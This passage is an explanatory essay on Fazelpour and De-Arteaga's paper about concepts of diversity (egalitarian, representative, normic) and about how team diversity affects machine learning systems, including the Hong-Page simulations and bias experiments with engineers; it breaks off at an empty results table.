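# Sina Fazelpour and Maria De-Arteaga on diversity in sociotechnical machine learning systems

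## The paper's question and its three concepts of diversity

In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, the philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the machine learning researcher Maria De-Arteaga examine what "diversity" means in machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, and how diversity could improve machine learning systems. They focus on sociocultural diversity, meaning differences among people in attributes such as gender, ethnicity or class. They argue that the word covers several distinct ideas, which call for different measurements, and that diversity helps a group only through particular mechanisms and under particular conditions. The preprint came out in July 2021, and the journal *Big Data & Society* published the final version in January 2022.

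Fazelpour studied engineering, medical biophysics and philosophy, and holds a joint post in computer science and in the social sciences and humanities, according to Northeastern University's profile page, *Sina Fazelpour*. De-Arteaga has a doctorate in machine learning and public policy, was at the University of Texas at Austin when the paper appeared, and joined the business school Esade for the 2025–26 academic year.

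By 2021, machine learning researchers were studying diversity in two ways. Some looked at the people who build systems, and claimed that more varied teams would produce less biased software. Others looked at a system's inputs and outputs, such as the photographs in a training set or the candidates an algorithm shortlists for a job. Researchers had found, for instance, that image classifiers made more mistakes on photographs of bridegrooms from Pakistan than on those from the United States, and had linked the gap to the narrow geographic range of the standard image collections. They then proposed formulas for measuring diversity and methods for raising the resulting scores.

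Fazelpour and De-Arteaga complain that this work rarely specified which kind of diversity a formula should capture, or how diversity should improve a team's performance. As a result, a developer can adopt a formula that does not fit the purpose, and a researcher can conclude that diversity makes no difference from an experiment in which it could not have had an effect.

Specialists still make much the same complaint. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, write that what diversity in AI means, and how it is supposed to solve ethical problems, is "seldom spelled out". *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that it is often unclear which of several definitions a paper on datasets is using. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that most current approaches concentrate on who is represented in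 a model's behavior and leave out other meanings of "diversity". These remarks come from an abstract and from reviews of earlier work, and they include no counts, so they are evidence that the problem persists but not of how common it is.

A sociotechnical system is a technical system considered together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. Two sociotechnical systems can therefore be completely different even if they use nearly the same algorithm. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of software that predicts who will default on a loan. A university can use the predictions to offer struggling students academic support, while a lending platform can use them to shame borrowers in public replies on their social network.

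They therefore consider a system's whole life cycle. An organization first formulates the problem by deciding what the system is for and what it will predict. Engineers then design and develop the system. The next stage is training data, where diversity can concern both the people and things the data describes and the labelers, whose judgments are the answers the model learns from. Once the system is in use, people combine its advice with their own judgment to make decisions that affect others.

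### The business case

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga study how diversity improves performance, but they reject at the outset the "business case" for diversity, the view that institutions should value diversity because, and insofar as, it improves their results. They object that this view leaves out the ethical and political grounds for diversity, which they consider more fundamental. They also object that it treats the absence of diversity as normal, so that people from marginalized communities have to justify their presence by improving performance.

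They are interested in *epistemic* benefits, meaning benefits to knowledge in a broad sense that includes learning, problem-solving and decision-making. They add that a business would not always want these benefits. For example, members of a group who question one another tend to agree later and more reliably, but a firm in a hurry may not want the delay.

Later experiments gave the objection some support. Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, found that the business case was far more common among Fortune 500 companies than the "fairness case", which presents diversity as the right thing to do. They then randomly assigned people to read one justification or the other. LGBTQ+ professionals, women looking for science and technology jobs, and African American students all expected to feel less at home in an organization that made the business case. Men looking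 for science and technology jobs showed no such effect. The participants read short texts and predicted their own feelings, so the experiments don't show what happens after somebody takes a job.

Giving up the business case, however, can make diversity harder to defend to decision-makers in AI. As Stinson and Vlaad point out, stronger notions of diversity often rest on moral arguments that do not connect with what these decision-makers care about. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga partly answer this problem by recognizing diversity's epistemic benefits without making its value depend on them, though this may not persuade an executive.

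### Context, concept and measure

The paper takes its vocabulary from *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, a 2018 philosophy of science article by Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues. They distinguish the context of diversity from the concept and the measure. The context is the background situation, which suggests which attributes matter. For example, a university looking at its incoming students may care about different attributes from a biotechnology firm looking at its staff. A concept is an understanding of what makes a group diverse, whichever attribute is considered. A measure is a formula for quantifying diversity under some concept. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga want researchers to choose the concept first because several formulas can fit the same one.

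Steel and colleagues give the example of Vancouver's 2017 street celebration of Vaisakhi, a harvest and New Year festival. About 50,000 people attended, most of them Sikhs. Whether that crowd was diverse depends on the concept of diversity used.

- On an *egalitarian* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its members are spread evenly over the categories. The crowd was not diverse, because nearly everyone belonged to one religion.
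- On a *representative* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its make-up matches that of some reference population. The crowd was diverse, because the main sects of North American Sikhism were present in proportion.
- On a *normic* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its members differ from a dominant or "non-diverse" category. The crowd was diverse, because most Canadians are Christians and most of the people at the festival were not.

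The example is vivid, but its verdicts differ partly because the categories and the comparison population change, not only because the concept of diversity does. The representative verdict depends on sorting people by sect and comparing them with North American Sikhs, whereas the other verdicts depend on sorting them by religion. If the same crowd were sorted by religion and compared with Canada as a whole, it would be highly unrepresentative.

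### One population, three rankings

A numerical example in the 2021 preprint keeps the categories and the population fixed. A society has four ethnic groups, A, B, C and D. A makes up 40% of the population and the others 20% each. Three smaller groups of people, G1, G2 and G3, are to be assessed. G1 has equal shares of A, B, C and D. G2 is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, with nobody from D. G3 is 20% B, 20% C and 60% D, with nobody from A.

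The most common measure of egalitarian diversity is Blau's index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, give people from different categories. For G1 the index is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75, the highest value possible with four categories. For G2 it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56, and for G3 it is also 0.56, because the index depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which category holds which share. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call this property symmetry. They also repeat a complaint from the research literature that people often use Blau's index out of convention, without having decided that they care about evenness.

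Evenness can matter for ethical and epistemic reasons. The ethical reason is equal participation. The epistemic reason is that if people's situations shape what they know and which hypotheses occur to them, a group with a wide spread of situations will explore more possibilities and be less likely to accept an unjustified assumption because everyone shares it. Some versions of the concept also weight the categories by how different they are. A gathering of Christians and Sikhs might then count as more diverse than one of Christians and Jews, if Christianity and Judaism are considered more similar.

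Representative diversity compares a group with the population. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share of the group and its share of the population. This is the fraction of the group that would have to change category to match the population exactly, so a lower number means a more representative group. G1 scores 0.15, G2 scores 0.20 and G3 scores 0.40.

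The ethical rationale for representative diversity comes from representative democracy. The epistemic rationale applies when the distribution of opinion already reflects the evidence. A news program that gives climate scientists and climate skeptics equal time is balanced in the egalitarian sense, but it misinforms its audience about the state of scientific opinion. Whether a group is representative also depends on the reference population. A panel that mirrored the general public would look quite different from one that mirrored climate scientists, and an engineering faculty can be representative of recent PhDs in the field but not of the university's undergraduates.

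Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mistakenly write in the preprint that G3 "might be seen as more diverse" than G2 in the representative sense. G2 is more representative, because it omits a category with 20% of the population, while G3 omits one with 40%. Straight-line distance from the population's proportions gives the same ranking, at 0.28 for G2 and 0.57 for G3. The correction helps their argument. G3 is further from the dominant category, so it has more normic diversity than G2 but less representative diversity. If it had more of both, the example would give no reason to separate the two concepts.

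For normic diversity, suppose that A is also the group that has long held most positions of power, and that D has been unjustly excluded from important decisions. A simple measure is the share of members outside A. G1 scores 0.75, G2 scores 0.40 and G3 scores 1.00. A is the non-diverse category because of its social standing, and a group with that standing need not be the largest. In a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men, men would still be the non-diverse category.

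The table adds two further groups, one that mirrors the population exactly and one that consists entirely of D.

| Group | Shares of A, B, C, D | Blau's index (higher is more egalitarian) | Distance from population (lower is more representative) | Share outside A (higher is more normic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| G2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
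| G3 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mirror of the population | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Of the three original groups, G1 ranks first on egalitarian diversity, and G2 and G3 tie. The representative order is G1, G2, G3, and the normic order is G3, G1, G2. An organization that replaced G2 with G3 would leave its egalitarian score unchanged, worsen its representative score and raise its normic score to the maximum.

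The group made up only of D shows that a completely uniform group can be maximally diverse in the normic sense. Steel and colleagues acknowledge this oddity and a second one, that a single person can be "diverse". On an egalitarian concept that makes no sense, since one person cannot be spread over several categories. Yet people often talk this way. Steel and colleagues searched for phrases such as "diverse student" and "diverse scientist" and readily found them in the titles of academic articles, where the phrases referred to people outside some assumed norm.

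The simple normic measure has a limitation too. A group made up entirely of B would also score 1.00, although D is the category that has suffered exclusion in the example. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga mention that comparing the group with an ideal distribution that deliberately favors the marginalized category would distinguish the two. Anyone using this alternative would have to defend the ideal they chose. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that explicit normic measures of any kind are rare.

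### Standpoint theory

The ethical case for normic diversity appeals to social justice, inclusion and opposition to domination. The epistemic case comes from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy which holds that the standpoints of marginalized or oppressed groups have an epistemic advantage in at least some contexts. On this view, people harmed by an arrangement are better placed to understand it than people who benefit from it, who have little occasion to notice how it works and may see it in a distorted way. Steel and colleagues imagine an expert panel on sexual harassment in a field dominated by white men. Standpoint theorists would expect a panel of women, especially one that included minority women, to produce better proposals than a panel of white men.

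That panel of women would be uniform in gender, so the argument supports normic diversity, not egalitarian diversity. The advantage comes from the women's relation to power rather than from a mix of genders. The philosopher Sandra Harding contrasts the inclusion of people whom science has shut out with "mere diversity", which would require a wide range of political views, among them white supremacism.

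Standpoint theorists hold that nobody has a standpoint simply by belonging to a group. This is their reply to the objection that the theory treats all women, or all members of an ethnic minority, as thinking alike. They define a standpoint as a critical understanding of a social position, which people achieve by engaging with the problems of that position, usually together with others who oppose the same injustice. Belonging to the group makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Many standpoint theorists also think that empirical research must determine whether a given standpoint helps with a given question, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite supporting work from biomedicine and the social sciences.

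The reply meets the objection, but it also weakens the link between the theory and any headcount. The share of members outside the dominant category reflects their social positions, but it doesn't show whether any of them have done the work that turns a position into a standpoint. An organization that recruits by category and expects insight to follow automatically makes the assumption that standpoint theorists reject. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga therefore say that the rationales for normic diversity rule out tokenizing uses of it.

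### Combining the concepts without conflating them

The management researchers David Harrison and Katherine Klein proposed a different set of three concepts, as Steel and colleagues recount. Their "variety" is egalitarian diversity. "Separation" is distance along a scale of attitudes, and is greatest when a group splits into equal camps at opposite extremes. "Disparity" is inequality in something valuable, such as pay or power, and is greatest when one person is at the top and everybody else is at the bottom. Harrison and Klein reserve variety for attributes that come in categories, and the other two for attributes that come in degrees. Steel and colleagues object that whether an attribute comes in categories or degrees often depends only on how a researcher chooses to record it. A researcher can record income as a figure or as a band, and may mean the same thing by "diverse" either way.

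People can also mix concepts of diversity on purpose. In British Columbia, organizers recruited members of the public to deliberate about a biobank, a store of human tissue for medical research. For representative diversity, they set approximate quotas from the Canadian census. But they guaranteed at least two places each to First Nations people and to people with genetic or chronic disabilities, because strict proportions might have left those groups without a voice on a subject that could affect them more than others. This combined representative and normic diversity, with a stated reason for each.

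Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against conflating the concepts, which happens when someone measures diversity under one concept and draws a conclusion that depends on another. Steel and colleagues find an example in Aparna Joshi and Hyuntak Roh's 2009 review of research on work teams. Joshi and Roh found that greater gender diversity was more likely to bring problems, such as social discord, in mostly male settings than in balanced ones, and that greater ethnic diversity was more likely to bring problems in mostly white settings. They understood diversity in the egalitarian sense and concluded that its negative effects are weaker where groups are already balanced.

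If that is right, adding a few men to an overwhelmingly female team should cause more trouble than adding men to a balanced one. In Steel and colleagues' view, the findings cannot support that prediction because they came from settings with large male or white majorities. The trouble might have come from homogeneity itself or from a socially dominant group being in the majority. Blau's index cannot separate the two explanations, since it gives a team of nine men and one woman the same score, 0.18, as a team of nine women and one man. Separating them would require evidence from teams in which the less powerful group is the majority.

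## How diversity can help or hurt a group's performance

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe two ways social diversity can improve a group's work. On the *cognitive pathway*, people from different backgrounds bring different knowledge and skills. On the *information elaboration pathway*, a mixed group shares, questions and combines information better than a uniform one, even if its members have the same knowledge and skills. The two pathways work under different conditions, so an experiment can test one and miss the other.

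### The cognitive pathway

The argument for diversity concerns tasks that are too hard for any one person to do reliably. People with similar backgrounds tend to have similar strengths and blind spots. A second person who thinks like the first adds little, because both get stuck in the same places. Someone with different strengths may see a way forward or catch an error that everyone else makes. A varied group also searches more widely, which matters when the best-known method may not be the best one available. It can therefore outperform a uniform group even if its members are somewhat less able on average.

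Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, distinguishes two benefits of diversity. Biases that point in different directions are less likely to produce a false consensus, and the group has more assumptions, methods and data to draw on. Jeong's example is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who explained things that European and American economists had not, partly because he was able and motivated to collect data on Argentina.

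The best-known formal support is Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths, for example 1, 4 and 11. It checks the point at each distance ahead, moves there if the value is higher, and stops when no step improves on its current point. With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. In a group, the second solver starts where the first got stuck, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value.

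In a simulation, Hong and Page compared a group of the ten solvers with the highest individual scores to a group of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the random group averaged 94.53 and the best group 92.56. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck at the same points. With groups of 20, the averages were closer, at 94.72 for the random group and 93.78 for the best group, because the best group had become more varied. Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability". A brief to the US Supreme Court cited this simulation result in support of diversity in the armed forces.

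They also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the optimum, that every solution short of the optimum can be improved by at least one solver, and that there is a single best solver. Under these conditions, for some sizes of group and pool, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the conditions.

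| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If each starting point is equally likely, solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75, and solvers 2 and 3 each average 0.69. Adding copies of solver 1 doesn't change its average, because they all stop at b. But solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. Even the two weaker solvers, 2 and 3, average 0.81 together, which is higher than any number of copies of solver 1 can reach.

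### Objections to Hong and Page

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, mainly criticizes the theorem's use of copies. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and this is the "random" group. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty will almost certainly give fifty copies of the single best solver. Thompson argues that the theorem amounts to little more than the unsurprising fact that all six solvers together do better than one solver repeated fifty times. An employer choosing among job applicants cannot hire copies of the best one. Thompson also showed that the theorem is false as originally stated, because it needs the condition that no two solutions have the same value.

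Hong and Page said in their original article that the identical copies are an artifact of the simplified version they proved, and that in a more general version the best solvers are only similar. This weakens the objection but leaves open how similar the best candidates for a real job would be. In Romaniega's version, which has no identical copies and uses assumptions meant to be more realistic, ability beats diversity.

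The simulation is better evidence than the theorem because it has no clones. Thompson reproduced its result but credited randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure compares solvers position by position, so it counts the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they are the same steps in another order. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. The advantage therefore comes from the range of steps a group can try, which is a good answer to Thompson on this point.

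Grim and colleagues also confirmed the original result, with the random group winning on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes, but they found a different problem with it. Because the values are random, a solver that does well on one landscape is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When they made neighboring points more alike, skill began to carry over from one landscape to another. The best performers won once smoothness passed a fairly low level, though narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Random groups regained the lead when solvers could draw on a wider range of steps.

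In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that in nearly half of cases the members of the random group had all twelve possible steps between them. The group won by trying almost everything, which a real team facing a large problem cannot do. Reijula and Kuorikoski then added a path of rising values that a group could climb by taking the right steps. Groups chosen for ability did better when they were small and the path needed few different steps, while diverse groups did slightly better when groups were larger and the path needed more.

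These models support the claim that a group of top scorers can be so alike that the group loses more from their similarity than it gains from their extra ability. They give no general reason to prefer variety to expertise.

A wider search may not require variety. Some simulations have found that groups mixing independent "mavericks" with conformists solve problems better than uniform groups. In *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy pointed out that such a mix also changes the average level of conformity. They found no substantial difference between mixed groups and uniform groups with the same average, except when they let agents persist for a while with an approach that was getting worse results. A team that hires people with unusual ideas but drops each idea at its first setback may therefore gain little from hiring them.

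### From social difference to cognitive difference

In all of these models, "diversity" means differences in how agents search or learn, not differences in gender or ethnicity. Social diversity can help in this way only if social differences correlate with cognitive differences that matter for the task. Hong and Page recognized this and warned that socially diverse groups often have more conflict and less mutual trust.

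The link between social and cognitive diversity is plausible for some tasks and weak for others. A person's position in society affects what they have seen and what they take for granted, which is useful when a team is deciding what counts as harassment. It much less obviously affects how someone sorts a list. Jeong adds that an organization can't always recruit for cognitive variety directly. It can look for different academic training on a résumé, but some assumptions, such as those tied to gender, are hard to recruit for except by including people with different social backgrounds.

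Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a review by Milliken and Martins, which found that socially diverse groups in organizations considered more and better alternatives. They also cite a study by Campbell and colleagues, which found that gender-diverse scientific teams produced better work, as measured by citations. Neither result isolates the effect of cognitive differences among members, because a diverse team may also discuss its ideas differently.

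### The information elaboration pathway

In the second pathway, diversity can weaken three tendencies that hurt uniform groups. People tend to assume that those who look like them know what they know, so they leave things unsaid. They feel pressure to agree, and dissent annoys them more when it comes from one of their own than from an outsider. They also tend to trust members of their own group more readily, so they check less and settle on an answer too soon. These tendencies can weaken even when the members of a mixed group all know the same things, as long as they expect to differ.

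*Diversity, Trust and Conformity* (Fazelpour and Steel, 2022) describes two experiments designed to separate this effect from the cognitive one. In the first, Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) had fraternity and sorority members each read a murder mystery and name a suspect. Groups of three from the same house then discussed the case for five minutes before a newcomer joined them, either from their own house or from another. The newcomer agreed with none, one or two of the three, which made six conditions.

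Groups joined by an outsider identified the culprit more often, whether or not anyone in the group already agreed with the outsider. Yet they were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well. The advantage was larger when the outsider had at least one ally, so it can't have come simply from the outsider bringing in a new opinion. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people who side with an outsider against a friend worry about the friendship, and so examine the reasons for the disagreement more closely. If they are right, asking members how well their team works is a poor way to find out whether diversity is helping.

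In the second experiment, Levine and colleagues (2014) had people trade real estate in a fictional online market. They gave the traders the information needed to work out each property's value and tested each person's ability to do so. The traders then sat in a room where they could see whom they would trade with. Ethnically diverse markets priced properties more accurately and were less prone to bubbles than markets where everyone had the same ethnicity, and differences in individual skill did not explain the gap. Levine and colleagues concluded that traders trusted the judgment of people of their own ethnicity too much and so accepted inflated prices without scrutiny.

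Fazelpour and Steel note that experiments of this kind rarely have more than a few hundred participants. They also doubt that the experiments completely remove cognitive differences. People from different ethnic groups could score equally well on a pricing test while using different methods, and the mix of methods could then help the group, as in Hong and Page's model. The sessions were also short, so they provide little evidence about friction that builds up over months. The murder mystery experiment divided people by fraternity or sorority, a much milder division than one with a history of exclusion.

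### Simulating distrust

A computer model can rule out hidden cognitive differences because the modeler decides how every agent thinks. In Fazelpour and Steel's first simulation, all agents learn in the same way. They choose repeatedly between two options, such as two medical treatments, without knowing the success rates. Option A works 50% of the time and option B 50.1%. In each round, an agent makes 1,000 attempts with the option it currently rates higher and also sees the results of the agents it is connected to. In 1,000 attempts, B produces on average one more success than A, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 either way, so misleading results are very common.

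An agent's belief about an option has two parameters, α and β, and its estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After seeing *s* successes in *n* tries, the agent updates the parameters to α + *s* and β + *n* − *s*. Because agents always choose the option they rate higher, an agent that stops choosing B learns nothing more about it unless another agent keeps trying it.

Fazelpour and Steel divided the agents into two social groups and had each agent weight evidence from the other group by a trust factor *w*. An agent with *w* = 1 trusts everyone equally, while one with *w* = 0.1 counts an outsider's 1,000 tries as 100. The distrust is unjustified, since outsiders' evidence is just as good. They ran each setting 10,000 times and counted a run as a success if every agent rated B higher after 3,000 rounds.

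In networks where everyone saw everyone else's results, groups with very low trust between subgroups (*w* = 0.005) did worst, groups with complete trust did second worst, and groups in between did better. With complete trust, everyone gives full weight to an unlucky set of results for B, so they may all abandon it. If the two subgroups discount each other's evidence, one of them is more likely to keep testing B long enough to correct the mistake.

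The "moderate" distrust is stronger than the word suggests. Two of the values that beat complete trust were 0.0125 and 0.025, at which an agent counts an outsider's 1,000 tries as 12.5 or 25. These values apply only to the model and don't show how much colleagues should trust one another. The benefit was greatest when the two groups were about equal in size, and it depended on every agent being connected to all the others. In a ring, where each agent sees only two neighbors, bad results already spread slowly. Distrust there slowed agreement but otherwise made little difference until it became severe, when it did serious harm.

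### Simulating pressure to agree

The second simulation concerns what people do when they privately disagree with their group. The success rates are now 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B. Agent *i* gives option A the utility

*u*ᵢ(A) = (1 − κ) × *p*ᵢ(A) + κ × *N*ᵢ(A)/*N*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ(A) is the agent's estimate of A's success rate and κ (kappa) is its tendency to conform. *N*ᵢ is the number of agents in its neighborhood, including itself, and *N*ᵢ(A) is the number of those *from its own social group* who chose A in the last round. Outsiders therefore reduce the pressure to conform just by being there, whatever they choose.

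Suppose κ is 0.0125 and all ten members of a uniform group chose A in the last round. One member now correctly believes that B is better. Its utility is 0.9875 × 0.50 + 0.0125 × 1 = 0.506 for A and 0.9875 × 0.51 = 0.504 for B, so it stays with A and doesn't reveal its doubts. If only five of the ten belong to its social group, its utility for A falls to 0.500, so it switches to B and the others see the result. But if κ is 0.05, the agent stays with A even in the mixed group, because its utility is 0.500 for A and 0.485 for B.

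The full simulation showed the same pattern. Conformity hurt every kind of group. Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when κ was low but above zero, and a single outsider was enough to produce some benefit. When κ was high, uniform groups did better, because each half of a mixed group tended to settle on a different option and stay there.

Fazelpour and Steel are cautious about applying this to real organizations, because their agents have no rank or reputation and never leave the group. In a real organization, distrust may drive out the minority and make the group uniform again, so they warn managers not to stir up distrust between employees. Their first model also does not reproduce the common finding that adding a few women to a mostly male field can make results worse.

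A deeper limitation is that the model assumes the link between diversity and distrust. In the model, groups whose members do not fully trust one another can do better, as Huang (2023) observes in *Landscapes and Bandits*. Experiments such as those of Phillips and Levine are needed to test whether social diversity creates that kind of distrust, and in the right amount.

Huang combined the two kinds of model. Agents search a landscape as in Hong and Page's simulation, but they see each point's value only roughly. They accept a trusted colleague's reading and check an outsider's for themselves. Distrust helped most when the agents used similar search methods, because they often reached the same points and could correct one another's readings, while agents with different methods rarely did. The two benefits therefore don't simply add up, and a team that already has a wide range of skills may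 gain less from the second pathway. Distrust never did harm in this model, but only because Huang included no drawbacks to it.

In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin (2024) modeled people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. They found that whether this tendency helps a community learn depends on the form it takes.

### What happens in real teams

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite five meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and report that the overall effect of social diversity on performance outside the laboratory ranges from positive to slightly negative. They give no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell from their summary whether the typical effect is large enough to matter. But this range of results does rule out the claim that a more diverse team can be expected to perform better.

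They offer several reasons for the spread in results. Many studies use measures such as Blau's index, which can give a mostly male team the same score as a mostly female one. Studies also differ in what they count as performance. Diversity can look good when researchers score the correctness of a team's answers and bad when they ask members how comfortable they felt, as in the murder mystery. Discomfort can also lower performance later if members of the dominant group respond by keeping others out.

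The effect of diversity also depends on the task. If one person can easily do the work, or if the rules prescribe every step, having people with different skills adds nothing. One of the meta-analyses, by van Dijk and colleagues in 2012, found that cognitive diversity helped most in complex tasks and those that called for innovation. The information elaboration pathway also requires that people interact and have some idea of who the others are.

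These explanations are reasonable, but with enough conditions to choose from, a researcher can explain away any disappointing result after the fact. The theory is easier to test if researchers name the pathway and the conditions before they collect the data.

A group can also fail to use what its members contribute. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a study by Hofstra and colleagues of three decades of US doctoral dissertations. Students from underrepresented groups were more likely than majority students to produce innovative work, but their innovations received less recognition and were less likely to lead to academic jobs. Diversity had produced new ideas through the cognitive pathway, but some of the benefit was lost because of how other academics judged those ideas.

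According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, diversity is more likely to help when members are open to social differences, power is fairly equal, the group is already somewhat mixed, and leaders support people from marginalized groups. An organization that brings in a few such people without these conditions, and then waits for results to improve, may be setting them up to fail. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga conclude that the benefits are most likely where people already value diversity for reasons other than performance. This is a problem for the business case, since an organization that cares about diversity only for the sake of performance is less likely to have the conditions that help diversity improve it.

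## Diversity among the people who design and label systems

### Problem formulation

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga consider a team's diversity critical during problem formulation, before anyone writes code. At this stage a team sets a goal, turns it into something an algorithm can predict, decides what actions the predictions may lead to, and tries to foresee whom those actions will affect. These choices mix factual knowledge with value judgments, so people with different experience can contribute a lot. Often the people who make these choices don't build the software. State governments in the US, for example, tend to hire outside firms to build tools that predict reoffending, but decide the tools' purpose themselves.

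A health algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed shows how much harm a poor problem formulation can do. Black patients had worse access to care and less money was spent on treating them, so the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite research suggesting that people's identities and social roles affect which hypothetical situations they foresee, so a more varied team might have asked what the cost figures left out. The example doesn't show that such a team would have done so, since they do not say who chose cost as the measure, and a health economist of any background could have raised the objection.

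A team also has to notice which parts of a job should not be turned into a prediction problem. Software can recommend courses, but a human counselor can also draw out a student's unexpected interests and calm their anxiety, which may matter especially to students who are the first in their family to attend university. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect a team that includes experienced counselors and student advocates to see this more easily. The useful differences here are partly in occupation, which a count of gender or ethnicity would not measure.

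Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that public debates about whether courts should use tools that predict reoffending may need to include Black, Latinx and Indigenous people in greater proportion than their share of the population, because the criminal justice system has disproportionately harmed their communities. This is an argument for normic diversity. Participation can also make a community trust the resulting tool more, which is good only if the tool deserves that trust. The extra trust is misplaced if officials invite people to speak and then ignore them.

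### Engineers working alone

Engineers then choose the training data, the model and the metric for judging it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think engineers' experiences may also help them foresee failures at this stage, but the main experiment they discuss showed no such benefit.

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 engineers. About 80% were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a research university, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's math test scores from biographical details on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers compared the 8.2 million predictions with the real scores. They also checked whether a program's prediction changed when they altered only an applicant's gender.

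Some engineers received training data that covered the population properly, while others received data with realistic gaps in who was included. Among those with the flawed data, some also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others got the reminder plus a short guide to correcting the problem. The flawed data caused most of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for them.

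Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reply that the setup left diversity little chance to help. The engineers worked alone, which removed the information elaboration pathway. They also had a fixed task and metric, and the researchers had obscured the variable names. An engineer who can't tell what a variable measures can't use her experience to judge whether it is misleading, so the cognitive pathway was weaker too.

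Fazelpour and De-Arteaga don't mention that errors in the experiment were correlated within demographic groups, especially among men, which supports their theory. Averaging two men's predictions therefore preserved their shared mistakes, while averaging a man's and a woman's canceled some mistakes out. If two programs' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their averaged error is (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of either program's error. Averaging leaves 80% of the variance at a correlation of 0.6 and 50% at a correlation of zero. So the cognitive pathway did operate, even on a rigid task. But Cowgill and colleagues report that averaging improved predictive performance, not that it reduced discrimination.

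### What would count against the theory?

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's explanation is plausible, and earlier research on teams had found that diversity matters less on routine tasks. But they offered it after seeing the result, and if a defender of diversity can always find a missing condition, no experiment can refute the theory.

Researchers could test Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's explanation by assigning engineers to mixed and uniform groups, then giving half the groups of each kind the original rigid task and the other half a more open version, with readable variable names and a choice of metric. If the explanation is right, mixed groups should have a larger advantage on the open task. The same advantage on both tasks, in an experiment large enough to detect a meaningful difference, would count against it. The broader theory would be in more doubt if mixed groups produced systems as biased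 as those of uniform groups even when their members could talk to each other, knew that they differed and helped to formulate the problem.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge that many companies give engineers tasks as restricted as the one in the experiment. If their reading of the experiment is right, such a company should not expect less biased software from hiring a more diverse group of engineers unless it also gives them more to decide.

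### Student pairs and practitioners

A later experiment removed some of these restrictions. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to prioritize possible features of an AI system for approving bank loans. Eight features promoted fairness (for example, finding other ways to assess customers with little credit history), eight threatened it (for example, extra scrutiny of applicants from low-income neighborhoods), and eight were neutral. The pairs discussed each feature and rated it from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

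Magalhães and colleagues called the thirteen pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ member "diverse". This definition is closer to normic than to egalitarian diversity, since two gay men would count as a diverse pair. A pair's pro-fairness score is the number of fair features it rated 4 plus the number of risky features it rated 1.

| Average per pair | 13 LGBTQ-diverse pairs | 14 heterosexual pairs |
|---|---|---|
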